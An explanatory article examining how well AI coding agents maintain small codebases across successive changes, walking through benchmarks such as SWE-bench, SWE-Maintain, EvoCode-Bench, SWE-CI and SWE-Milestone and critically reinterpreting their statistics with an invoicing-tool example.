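# Can AI coding agents keep a small codebase working through successive changes?

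## What maintaining a codebase means and how a coding agent does it

Software maintenance is the work of changing a program after people have started to use it. This includes fixing faults that users report, adding features they ask for and adapting the code to new rules they have to follow. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long-running maintenance, cites the classic estimate that maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of what a piece of software costs over its lifetime. Coding agents now do part of this work. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done. An agent that can make one change well may not be able to make several in a row and leave the program working after each.

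### The basic terms, with an invoicing tool as the example

As a hypothetical example, a company uses a small program to write invoices. Each invoice has one line per product, with a price and a tax rate. The program works out the tax on each line, rounds it to the nearest cent and adds up the rounded amounts. If an invoice has three lines of €1.02 each, taxed at 20%, the tax on each line is 20.4 cents, which rounds to 20, so the total tax is 60 cents.

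The program's files are kept in a repository, which the code-hosting company GitHub compares in its glossary to a project folder that also keeps every file's revision history. The code in the repository is the codebase. A commit is a saved change to one or more files, stored with its author, date and usually a short message. A patch is the set of edits that makes up one change, often stored as a text file in which a minus sign marks each line to remove and a plus sign each line to add. Requests tend to arrive as issues, which are notes that report a fault or suggest an improvement. To address an issue, a developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's collaborators accept or reject. If they accept it, they merge it into the main version.

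A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with an expected one. One test for the invoicing tool could build the three-line invoice above and check that the tax comes to 60 cents. All the tests together form the test suite. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) suggests judging a suite by imagining an imp who may damage the program in simple ways, such as switching off a line or reversing a condition, but may not touch the tests. If the suite is sound, any damage the imp does makes at least one test fail. Tests still never prove the absence of bugs, as Fowler warns, because they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check.

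A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. Chen and colleagues count one whenever a change makes a previously passing test fail. This is the practical way to automate the count, but it misses regressions that only a customer would notice.

Continuous integration is the practice of merging everyone's changes into one shared version at least once a day, with an automatic test run each time. Fowler illustrates it with one small change. He copies the latest code and runs the test suite before editing anything, so that he won't mistake an existing failure for one he caused. He edits the program and its tests, then fetches whatever his colleagues have merged in the meantime and runs the suite again. This time a test fails, although each change worked on its own. A colleague had moved some logic out of a function and into the places that call it, and Fowler had added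 a call that the colleague could not have known about. He makes the same adjustment in his own code and sends the result to the shared repository, where a server takes a fresh copy and repeats the tests. According to IEEE's *Continuous integration*, the practice needs a single authoritative version of the code, a fully automated build, and a test suite that people trust enough to act on.

Now suppose that three requests for the invoicing tool arrive, one after another:

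1. Add discounts, so that a user can take a percentage off any line.
2. Add an export to CSV, a plain-text table format that spreadsheets can open.
3. Round tax once per invoice instead of once per line.

The last request would change the tax on the three-line invoice from 60 cents to 61, because 20% of €3.06 is 61.2 cents.

### How an agent works through one request

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software that gives the model tools and controls its input, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness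 runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

A coding agent can work with very few tools. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a harness with six: list a folder, search, read, edit, run the tests, and submit. With those, an agent might handle the discounts request as follows.

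To find where the program calculates prices, the agent first searches the files for a word such as "tax" or "total" and gets back the matching lines.

The agent then reads the code around those lines, often a section at a time. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) sorted the actions in 143,209 recorded agent runs. Under one generic harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.9% of its reads with a command that prints a chosen range of lines, and the later Claude Opus 5 made 57.7%. Reading this way reduces the amount of text the agent takes in, but it also means the agent may edit a file it has only partly read.

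The agent then edits the code. In the six-tool harness, it supplies a piece of existing text and its replacement, and the harness rejects the edit if the old text matches more than one place. A careful agent also adds a test for the discount.

The agent then runs the tests, and the harness returns the number that passed and the end of the failure log. If any failed, the agent goes back to reading and editing. The order can vary. In *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the example task is to fix failing tests, so the agent runs the test suite at the start and again at the end.

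Finally, the agent stops, usually when the model decides to. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops working on an ordinary request when it judges that it has finished or needs more information. Some harnesses add a condition. The six-tool harness blocks submission until the agent has run the tests on its latest edits, but this does not guarantee that all the tests passed.

Agents differ a good deal in how much of this they do. Badertdinov and Golubev compared models on 110 Python tasks from spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per task and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6, under the same harness but with GPT set to medium reasoning effort and Claude to high. For both models roughly one action in eight edited a file, and close to three in ten read one. (These shares are approximate: the program that sorted the actions agreed with a panel of six language models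 on 82.4% of a sample.)

Whether an agent checks its own patch also depends partly on the effort setting, which the user chooses. Claude Opus 4.8, run in Claude Code, took 31.3 actions per task at the lowest setting and 54.4 at the highest. The share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit to the program rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Badertdinov and Golubev also flag runs in which an agent edits the program and finishes without a passing test after the last edit. This is one of eight traits they use to describe an agent's working style. Together, the traits were distinctive enough to identify the correct model and harness out of 111 combinations 85.1% of the time.

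A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (word fragments). Everything the agent reads, including the output of every command, uses up this window. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. This is called compaction, and Anthropic warns that it can lose detailed instructions from early in the session.

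A new session loses more. In Claude Code, it starts without the earlier conversation and has only the repository and any notes that the user or the agent saved. An agent that receives the CSV request in a new session therefore finds the discount code in the files, but finds the reasons for it only if somebody wrote them down.

### What "small" means

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three successive changes, reconstructed from the histories of 50 real Python projects. Most of the projects are tools for developers, command-line programs or libraries for sending web requests. The median project has 1,744 lines of Python in 14 modules (single files of code), and the middle half range from 977 to 5,208 lines. The smallest has 160 lines and the largest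 128,632, so the typical project is small but not every one is.

The changes are also small. For a typical change, the original developers edited one file and 17 lines, not counting tests, and the agent receives a 24-word instruction. The invoicing tool and its three requests are of similar size.

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark in the field, draws on much larger projects than SWE-Maintain, averaging 438,000 lines, but the

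edits are of similar size, with a median of only about 15 lines in SWE-bench. At roughly ten tokens per line, the median SWE-Maintain project has fewer than 20,000 tokens. Claude 2, a model from 2023, could already take in 100,000, so an agent could read the whole project before changing anything. Difficulty finding the right file is therefore a weak explanation for an agent breaking a program of this size.

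### Three conditions of correct maintenance

A change is correct maintenance if three things are true once it is in place:

1. The program does what the new request asked for.
2. Earlier behaviour that people still want has survived.
3. The next developer or agent can still change the code.

The words "still want" are there because some requests deliberately end an old behaviour. Once the invoicing tool rounds tax per invoice, the test that expects 60 cents should fail, and somebody has to update it to 61. Amounts that the request did not touch should stay the same. Pan and colleagues retire an old test at the point where the developers deliberately changed the behaviour it checks. A change passes their stricter measure only if all the remaining earlier tests pass along with the tests for the new request.

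It is harder to establish whether code can still be changed. Chen and colleagues use the ISO/IEC 25010 standard, which in their paraphrase defines maintainability as the degree to which people can modify software effectively without introducing defects or lowering its quality. Tests run on the day of a change don't measure this. As they point out, a brittle fix with a hard-coded answer can pass exactly the same tests as a clean, extensible one, and the difference appears only when the code has to change again. Researchers can measure properties of the code that they hope predict trouble, such as its complexity, or they can give the code to an agent with another request and see how well it does. Pan and colleagues did the latter, and attributed most of the disadvantage of building on an agent's earlier work to tests that were already failing rather than to code that was harder to change.

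### How SWE-bench scores a single change

In a single-change benchmark, each task starts from code the developers wrote and is graded separately. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern with *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the developers had merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then removed candidates that failed to install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

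Each task has an issue, a starting commit (the state of the repository just before the developers dealt with the issue), and the developers' patch, split into edits to the program and edits to the tests. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests in the edited test files with and without the developers' fix. Tests that failed without the fix and passed with it became the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether a patch resolves the issue. Tests that passed both times became the pass-to-pass tests, which check whether a patch broke something. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

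If the discounts request were such a task, a fail-to-pass test might build an invoice with 10% off one line and check the total. It would fail on the starting code, which has no discounts. The test that expects 60 cents of tax on the undiscounted invoice would be a pass-to-pass test.

The agent receives the issue and the starting code but never sees the hidden tests, which are the tests that the developers added with their fix. To grade a patch, a script restores the starting commit, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the test files. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the results counts as failed. Jimenez and colleagues call a patch "Breaking Resolved" if it meets the request but breaks earlier behaviour, and such a patch scores the same as one that does nothing. The protocol therefore penalises regressions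 within a single change, but only if they show up in the test files that the developers edited for that fix.

In the first experiments, which used no agents, a search program picked out files that looked relevant and the model wrote its patch in one go. Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the tasks. Agents have since replaced that setup, and the benchmark has had many successors. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified, which has more reliable tasks; SWE-bench Pro, which has longer, harder tasks; and versions for Java and other languages.

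SWE-bench discards each patch after grading it. Before the next task from the same project, the version-control software removes every edit and restores that task's own starting commit. Under this protocol, the three requests for the invoicing tool would be three unrelated tasks. An agent working on the CSV export would start from the developers' version of discounts instead of the discount code it had written itself.

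## One change solved and a whole sequence kept working

Suppose an agent builds the CSV export on top of its own discount code. The export works, but while editing the shared code the agent drops discounted lines from the tax total. The change still counts as a success under task resolution, which requires only the tests for the current request to pass. It fails under cumulative resolution, which also requires every earlier test that is still valid to pass.

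SWE-bench discards each patch, so it can't measure cumulative resolution over several changes. That requires a sequence benchmark, in which each task starts from the code the agent left after the previous one.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of making each change without breaking something, regardless of how its earlier changes went. Its chance of getting through n changes is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three changes, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. To have a 90% chance of getting through twenty, it would need a 99.5% success rate on each change, which is only 4.5 percentage points higher on a single-change benchmark.

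Real outcomes aren't independent, mainly because errors stay in the code. If the fifth change breaks the tax total and nobody notices, the total is still wrong after the sixth, however well the agent handles the sixth request. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of making each change without breaking anything. If every break disappeared before the next change, the program would be fully working after 95% of changes. If no break is ever repaired, the program works after a given change only when that change and all the earlier ones introduced no errors. Over 20 changes, it would then be fully working after an average of 61% of them (the mean of 0.95, 0.95² and so on up to 0.95²⁰). An unrepaired error may also cause new ones, for instance if the agent reads the broken code and assumes it is intended.

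Successes can also cluster in some projects, which raises the chance of finishing a whole sequence. Suppose an agent never breaks anything in half of its projects and succeeds on 90% of changes in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it gets through twenty changes in 56% of projects instead of 36%. The 36% is therefore a reference point rather than a forecast, and finding the real figure requires testing agents on sequences of changes.

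### Grading that stops at the first failure

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks, each a series of 5 to 15 requests, or rounds, for a total of 227 rounds. The agent's code and conversation carry over from one round to the next. After each round, a script tests the new request and every earlier one that is still in force. The tests run the program and check its outputs rather than how the code is written, because two correct agents may build quite different programs. The agent gets the next request only if every test passes. Otherwise, the task ends and all remaining rounds score zero.

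In one 15-round task, the agent builds dpipe, a command-line tool that processes CSV files and must always give the same output for the same input. Round 5 changes how the tool computes and stores checksums, the short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. Round 10 renames the field that holds them. Round 15 switches the algorithm for another set of codes and adds one small feature. The tests after round 15 cover the requirements of all fifteen rounds, even though the last request looks like a local edit.

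Shen and colleagues report two main scores. For the multi-round score, MT@4, each agent makes four attempts at each task, and a round earns credit if at least one attempt reaches it and passes. MT@4 is the share of a task's rounds that earn credit, averaged over the 26 tasks. For the single-round score, SR, the agent gets one attempt at each round, starting from code that already includes the benchmark's reference solution for the earlier rounds.

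Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.0 on MT@4 and 76.7 on SR, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.4 and 74.4. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest SR of the 13 agents, 78.9, but came third on MT@4 with 44.0. For 12 of the 13 agents, SR was 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4. Opus 4.7 reached the end of 11 of the 26 tasks in at least one of its four attempts, and GPT-5.5 reached the end of 10.

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the state of the agent's own code, but the scoring rules alone could produce a gap this large. On a nine-round task, which is about the average length, an agent that passes each round with probability 0.767 (Opus 4.7's SR), no matter whose code it starts from, would have an expected MT@4 of 33 if its four attempts always failed at the same round. If the attempts were independent, the expected score would be 69. Opus 4.7 scored 54.0, which is between the two. Stopping at the first failure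 lowers the score, and taking the best of four attempts raises it. Comparing MT@4 with SR can't separate either effect from that of damage in the inherited code.

The decline over rounds has a similar problem. Averaged over all agents, the pass rate was 46.7% in round 1, 36.4% in round 2, 26.9% in round 3, 22.8% in round 4 and 21.3% in round 5. An agent can't pass a round without passing all the earlier ones, so on a fixed set of tasks the rate could not rise. All 26 tasks have at least five rounds, so dividing each rate by the one before it gives how often an agent that passed one round also passed the next, which was 78%, 74%, 85% and 93%. The increase in the later rounds is partly because the weaker agents and the harder tasks had dropped out. SR stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, so the later requests are not much harder in themselves.

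Shen and colleagues found that 57.0% of failed rounds in the multi-round setting were solvable from the reference code, rising above 80% beyond round 12. These figures need care because the agent never got to try at least five in six of the "failed" rounds. An attempt ends with its first failure, and they count 21,234 failed rounds but only 3,342 failed attempts.

Agents did not get through several rounds reliably. In round 1, 31.4% of the agent and task combinations passed in all four attempts. By round 3 only 7.7% did, although 26.9% still passed at least once. People usually give an agent one attempt at a job, so MT@4 overestimates the success they would see. More than half of the combinations never passed round 1, which requires a substantial first version of the program, so the benchmark tests maintenance only for the stronger agents and is mostly a test of initial development for the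 weaker ones.

### Requests that reverse earlier ones

Of the 227 rounds, 110 include a request that adjusts earlier behaviour (a correction) or overturns a basic assumption (a conflict). Changing the invoicing tool's tax rounding would be one example. The agent has to recognise that the old rule no longer applies and remove it everywhere without changing anything else.

In the first three rounds, agents passed 43.2% of the rounds that added something, 31.9% of those with a correction and 25.0% of those with a conflict. Shen and colleagues conclude that revising a requirement itself makes a round harder. This is doubtful, at least for corrections, because the additions include the first round, which has the highest pass rate and normally contains nothing to correct. The average pass rate in rounds 2 and 3 is 31.7%, almost the same as for corrections. In rounds 4 to 6, all three rates were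 about 24%.

The types of failure do differ with the kind of change. The researchers labelled each failure with the help of a language model and checked the labels by hand. Regressions made up 2.4% of failures in rounds that added something and 11.2% in rounds that corrected something. In conflict rounds, 14.9% of failures came from old behaviour that the agent had left in place, such as dpipe still writing the checksum files that round 5 had abolished. In every group, most failures came from missing functionality.

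Agents did much better on the four tasks that kept the requirements in a document in the repository. The request in these tasks may say only that the specification has changed, and the agent has to open the file and find what is different. The average MT@4 across all agents was 50.1 on these tasks, compared with 20.9 on tasks with short follow-up messages and 20.7 on tasks where every message gave detailed requirements. Eleven of the 13 agents did best on the document tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 100 on them, meaning at least one attempt passed in every round, compared with 33.1 on the tasks with short messages and 35.5 on those with detailed ones.

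A possible reason is that a file always holds the current requirements in one place, while a conversation holds every version in the order they came up. Shen and colleagues say that four tasks are too few to establish this. The document tasks also use different programs from the others, and nobody ran the same task with and without the document.

### Regressions over months of development

The EvoCode-Bench requests are written for the benchmark, while Chen and colleagues built SWE-CI from real project histories. Each of its 100 tasks has a starting commit and a target commit from one of 68 Python projects, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents work towards the target in up to 20 iterations, using the target version's tests as a guide rather than following the developers' intermediate commits.

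Two agents share the work, normally running on the same model. The "architect" looks at the tests that the current code fails and writes one to five requirements in ordinary language. The "programmer" reads these and edits the code. An external system then runs the tests, and the architect starts again from the new results. Neither agent may run tests, so the programmer can't find out that it has broken something until the iteration is over. SWE-CI therefore probably counts more regressions than the same models would cause if they could test their own patches, as the agents in the previous section usually could.

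To score progress, Chen and colleagues first compare the number of tests that pass now with the numbers that passed at the start and at the target. If 100 tests passed at the start and 150 pass at the target, then 130 passing tests give a value of 30/50, or 0.6. Below the starting level the value is negative and the scale changes: with 80 passing tests it is −20/100, or −0.2. EvoScore is a weighted average of these values over all iterations:

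EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γⁿaₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

a₁ is the value after the first iteration, aₙ is the value after the last, and γ is a number the researchers choose. Every iteration counts equally when γ = 1, and later ones count more when γ is larger. The researchers reason that code that is easy to change should still allow progress late in the sequence. If the values after two iterations are 0.2 and 0.6, EvoScore is 0.40 with γ = 1 and 0.47 with γ = 2.

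EvoScore depends only on the number of passing tests, so an iteration that fixes ten and breaks three scores the same as one that fixes seven and breaks none. The paper's zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no iteration broke a passing test, distinguishes these cases. Most of the 20 models had a rate below 0.25, and only two, both Claude Opus models, were above 0.5.

By the arithmetic above, an agent could have these rates even if it rarely broke anything in a single iteration. If it used all 20 iterations and the outcomes were independent, a zero-regression rate of 0.25 would mean that 93% of its iterations caused no regressions, and a rate of 0.5 would mean 97%. The stronger models also tended to finish in fewer iterations, which gave them fewer chances to break something and may explain some of the Opus models' lead.

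Chen and colleagues also found that, as a task went on, regressions became more common for 12 of the 20 models, and each regression tended to affect fewer tests for 11. Both splits are close to even, so they are weak evidence of any general trend.

The same paper compares the agents' code with the developers' code on problems that the agents solved. For 15 of the 20 models, the agents' code scored better on Pylint, a program that checks Python code against conventions such as line length and naming. The developers' code scored better than that of all 20 models on a maintainability index, which partly reflects how many separate paths run through the code. The agents had also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers used their extra lines to split the code into cleaner parts, while the agents made the smallest edit that worked. That is plausible, but the index is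 calculated from the text of the code, so a worse value predicts trouble with later changes but doesn't show that any occurred.

### When the agent carries on after a mistake

A benchmark can show how an early error affects later work only if the agent keeps working after the error. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets up its benchmark this way. *EvoClaw* (Deng and Chen) describes the same benchmark under another name.

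It has 98 tasks from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. Each task is a milestone, a group of related commits that together deliver one piece of functionality. The agent reads a specification, edits the code and submits. While the grader tests a copy, the agent moves on to any milestone whose prerequisites it has submitted, continuing from the code as it left it. The developers' own changes for a milestone average 570 lines, compared with about 33 for a SWE-bench task, so the scores provide little direct evidence about small jobs like the invoicing tool.

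The main score gives partial credit. Recall is the share of a milestone's fail-to-pass tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision measures how much of the agent's effect on the tests was for the better:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. An average milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 tests that have to keep passing. If an agent gets 15 of the 17 to pass and breaks 5 of the others, its score is 0.82. If it breaks 50, the score falls to 0.38. With that many tests, one mistake in code that many functions use can easily break 50.

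Frontier models scored above 80% on isolated milestones, each starting from the correct code. When the milestones were done in sequence, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness. The drop was largest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents rarely completed a milestone with every test passing. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 13.37%, and most of the completed milestones came early in the sequence.

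The 80% partly reflects how the team built the benchmark. Annotators ran a strong agent on the isolated milestones and added missing details to the specifications until such models scored 80% to 90%. This shows that the milestones are feasible one at a time, as the comparison requires, but it doesn't independently measure how good agents are at isolated work.

Deng and colleagues also tracked every test that went from passing to failing until it recovered or the run ended. In the later milestones, a growing share of the failures were inherited from earlier milestones or were tests that could no longer run. Agents repaired some of their earlier mistakes, but new ones accumulated faster. This is more direct evidence against independence than EvoCode-Bench can offer, because here the agents attempted the later tasks on damaged code.

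The team's explanation is that agents can still add features late in a sequence but fail to protect existing ones. Over a run, total new functionality kept growing almost linearly while precision levelled off. The explanation seems right about precision but seems to overstate how well agents add new features. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had a precision of 37.84% and a recall of 56.32%. A score above 80% on isolated milestones requires a recall of at least 67%, so agents also implemented less of what each milestone asked for when they worked in sequence.

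Familiarity with the code helped for a while. In the first half of a sequence, after initially exploring the code, agents needed up to 17% fewer steps per milestone than when they worked on milestones in isolation, because they had already read much of the code. Towards the end they needed more steps because they spent their time debugging.

Deng and Chen extended the fitted curve beyond the data and estimated that Opus 4.6 would level off at about 45% as the sequence grew longer. This is a rough guess because each project had only 9 to 23 milestones to fit, and it covers only one model, which later models have replaced.

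Despite its name, SWE-EVO measures something different from these benchmarks. Deng and colleagues describe tasks that each combine all the changes between two releases of a project into one large request and start from the developers' code. The agent must preserve existing behaviour while making a large edit, but it never has to build on code it wrote for an earlier request.

### How scores changed with newer models

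Scores on single changes have nearly reached the maximum. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% as of 1 September 2026. Scores on sequences of changes have also risen, but they started much lower and have improved less evenly.

In SWE-CI, each company's newer model always had a higher EvoScore than its older one, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. In SWE-Milestone, Claude Opus scored 25.85% in version 4.5 and 36.29% in version 4.6, and Claude Sonnet rose from 15.16% to 29.58% between the same versions. Sonnet's share of fully completed milestones rose only from 5.49% to 5.88%, so almost all of its improvement was in partial credit. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 specialised for coding, scored 13.46%, compared with 23.30% for the ordinary GPT-5.2.

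In EvoCode-Bench, Opus 4.7 scored ten points higher than Opus 4.6 on MT@4 and two points lower on SR. Shen and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 at high reasoning effort and Opus 4.6 at its default setting. The results might mean that the newer model is better at keeping a program working and no better at single requests, though the effort setting could account for some of the difference.

The leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* has results for models from late 2026. In this benchmark, the agent writes a small program from scratch and then extends it several times. The 36 problems have 196 checkpoints in total, one for each version of a program. The isolated rate in the table is the share of checkpoints at which the program passes the tests for the current request. The strict rate is the share at which the agent has solved the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. Both rates come from the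 agent's own code, unlike SR in EvoCode-Bench.

| Model | Effort setting | Isolated rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 17.35% | 9.18% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | high | 21.94% | 9.69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 20.92% | 8.16% |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 28.06% | 14.80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high | 32.14% | 14.29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 27.55% | 13.27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 29.59% | 14.29% |
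| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 31.63% | 16.33% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, the isolated rate rose by 12 percentage points and the strict rate by 5. The strict rate has risen little since GPT-5.5, which solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints by that standard, compared with 32 for GPT-6 Astra. For every model in the table, the strict rate is between 39% and 53% of the isolated rate, with no clear trend. Newer agents satisfy more requests, but about half the time when they satisfy one, they have already failed at least one earlier checkpoint.

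These numbers are low partly because the tests are demanding. The agent sees a specification with some examples but not the tests, so it has to work out the edge cases itself. Opus 5.5 passed the core tests, which cover the main behaviour, at 73.98% of checkpoints.

Small differences between models on this leaderboard mean little. Snorkel AI lists three entries for GPT-5.3-Codex with the same harness version and effort setting, and their strict rates range from 8.16% to 11.22%. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse at extra-high effort than at medium, with a strict rate of 12.76%. In late November 2026, the leaderboard had no results for Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

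## Failures handed from one change to the next

An inherited test failure occurs when a test of an earlier change is already failing as the next change begins. For example, an agent's discount code might get the total wrong for a 100% discount, so a hidden test of the discounts request fails. If nobody repairs the code, that test is still failing when work on the CSV export starts, and the faulty code may cause the agent to fail at the export too.

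The discount code might also pass all its tests and still make the next change harder. If the agent put the calculation inside the function that prints the invoice, the export can't use it until somebody moves it out. When code passes its tests but is written in a way that makes it harder to change, that extra difficulty is called code debt.

The two problems need different remedies. Better checking after each change would catch the wrong total, while tidier code would make the export easier to add. But a single run through a sequence can't show which problem, if either, caused the failure, because the export may have been the harder request. Testing this requires giving the same agent the same export request in a codebase where the discount code works.

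### One task, two starting points

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain around this comparison. The agent attempts the second and third changes of each three-change sequence twice, once starting from code that contains the developers' patches for the earlier changes, as in SWE-bench, and once from code that contains its own patches. The request, model, limits and hidden tests are the same in both settings, and every attempt runs in a new session.

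*ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of related bugs, also tests agents on its bugs both in sequence and starting from correct code. Unlike ChainSWE, SWE-Maintain sorts the comparisons by whether the inherited code already fails a test.

Before testing any agents, the team applied the developers' patches in order and confirmed that each change's tests still passed after the later changes, except where the developers had deliberately changed the tested behaviour. A test that fails in an agent's sequence therefore points to the agent's code rather than a contradiction between the requests. Of the 200 later changes, 145 extend, modify or depend on something from an earlier change.

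The team ran five coding systems on the 100 sequences: Claude Code, OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, SE-Agent and Agentless. Agentless follows a fixed procedure of finding the fault, writing a patch and checking it, so it isn't an agent in the usual sense. Each system ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each sequence had two later changes, so a full set would be 2,000 pairs of attempts, and the team completed 1,996.

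Both settings start from identical code, so any difference in success rates on the first change should reflect chance. The difference was 1.8 percentage points, in favour of the runs that went on to build on the agent's own work. Those runs were therefore slightly ahead before any disadvantage at the later changes.

### What agents lost by building on their own work

When agents built on their own code, task resolution on the later changes was 5.6 points lower (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2, allowing for chance variation between projects). It was lower for all ten combinations of system and model, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. The average gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

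Cumulative resolution, which also requires the earlier tests to pass, fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna, completed all three changes with all tests passing in 24% of sequences.

In 68% of the later attempts on their own code, agents started from a program that already failed an earlier test. The table separates these attempts from the rest. All differences are in percentage points, and a negative number means agents did worse on their own code.

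| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Cumulative resolution from developers' code | Cumulative resolution from agent's code | Difference | Difference in task resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later changes | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes all earlier tests, next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

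Agents that inherited a failure almost never ended with a fully working program. Part of that 21.9-point gap is due to the definition, because an unrepaired failure counts against every later change. The 7.6-point loss in task resolution is more informative, because it means agents also did worse on the new request itself. Weighted by the number of pairs, this group accounts for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost overall.

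The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed every earlier test. The last row excludes 10 pairs in which the agent had accidentally solved the next task during its earlier work, because these would have made its own code look like a better starting point than it was. It also excludes 18 pairs that the team couldn't check. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1).

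Pan and colleagues conclude that building on agents' work causes problems mainly through inherited test failures, and that agent-written code which passes the earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code. The first conclusion follows from the table. The second is a little too strong, because the interval for task resolution alone runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so the results are compatible with a loss of more than three points on the new request.

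The team also looked for signs of code debt within the 619 pairs. In 36 of them, the agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own. None of the six properties tested of the agent's earlier change, such as its size, its complexity and how much other code depended on it, predicted these cases. With only 36 cases, however, the analysis could have missed all but a strong relationship. Extra effort would be another sign of debt, but when agents succeeded from both starting points, they used about 3% more tokens starting from their own code, a difference within the range of chance.

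### A copied mistake and a narrow fix

Two of the sequences show how an earlier change can spoil a later one. Both come from Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The first request in python_unidiff, a library for reading patches, was for a helper that reads a patch from text. The developer wrapped the text so the library could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the text into lines, which removed the characters that mark the end of each line. The rest of the library needed those characters, so the hidden tests failed.

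The next request was to make the library's main constructor, which creates a patch object, accept text as well. The agent wrapped the text correctly and passed when it started from the developer's version. When it started from its own version, it read the line-splitting code it had written earlier and reused the same method, so the program now had the same mistake in two places.

In parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules of recurring jobs, the first request was to make the code work under Python 3. Python 3 had dropped `xrange`, a function the library used for counting. The developer defined the old name once, at the top of the file, so that it worked everywhere. The agent replaced it only in the function the request concerned.

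Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next one. Later commits to the project added code that used `xrange` again. The third request was to accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent succeeded when it started from the developer's version. When it started from its own, 8 of 10 tests failed because code unrelated to weekdays used `xrange`, which was undefined.

Only python_unidiff fits Pan and colleagues' definition of an inherited test failure, although they present both cases as examples of the same problem. In parse_crontab, the agent's code passed every test after each of the first two changes, so that case is closer to code debt.

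It is also an odd example of debt. The new code came from the project's developers, who could rely on their own definition of `xrange`. Anyone adding the same code to the agent's version would have seen the error the first time they ran it. It is unclear how the code got into the agent's version, since Pan and colleagues say they leave out commits between the selected changes.

### Other explanations for the result

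Most of the 68% probably reflects requests that agents never completed, rather than working code that they broke. Averaged over the ten combinations, agents building on their own work resolved only 43% of the first changes. The other 57% became inherited failures for the second change without the agent having broken anything that worked. A stronger model would pass on fewer failures just by completing more requests.

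The agents also never saw the tests they failed. In an ordinary project, the tests for the discounts would be in the repository, and an agent adding the CSV export could run them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running earlier tests after every change. Their 68% comes from agents working without those tests, so it is weak evidence about a team that keeps them in the repository.

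Hidden tests can also be unfair if the request doesn't say enough. The instructions for 137 of the 300 changes are based on short commit titles. Pan and colleagues argue that vague instructions don't explain the loss in cumulative resolution, because the loss was smaller for these changes (12.3 points) than for the others (15.5 points).

Some inherited failures are hardly code defects. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding request, so the feature was missing. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched signatures (a signature is the list of inputs a function accepts). If the developers called a function `apply_discount` and the agent called it `discount_line`, a test that calls `apply_discount` fails even if the calculation is right.

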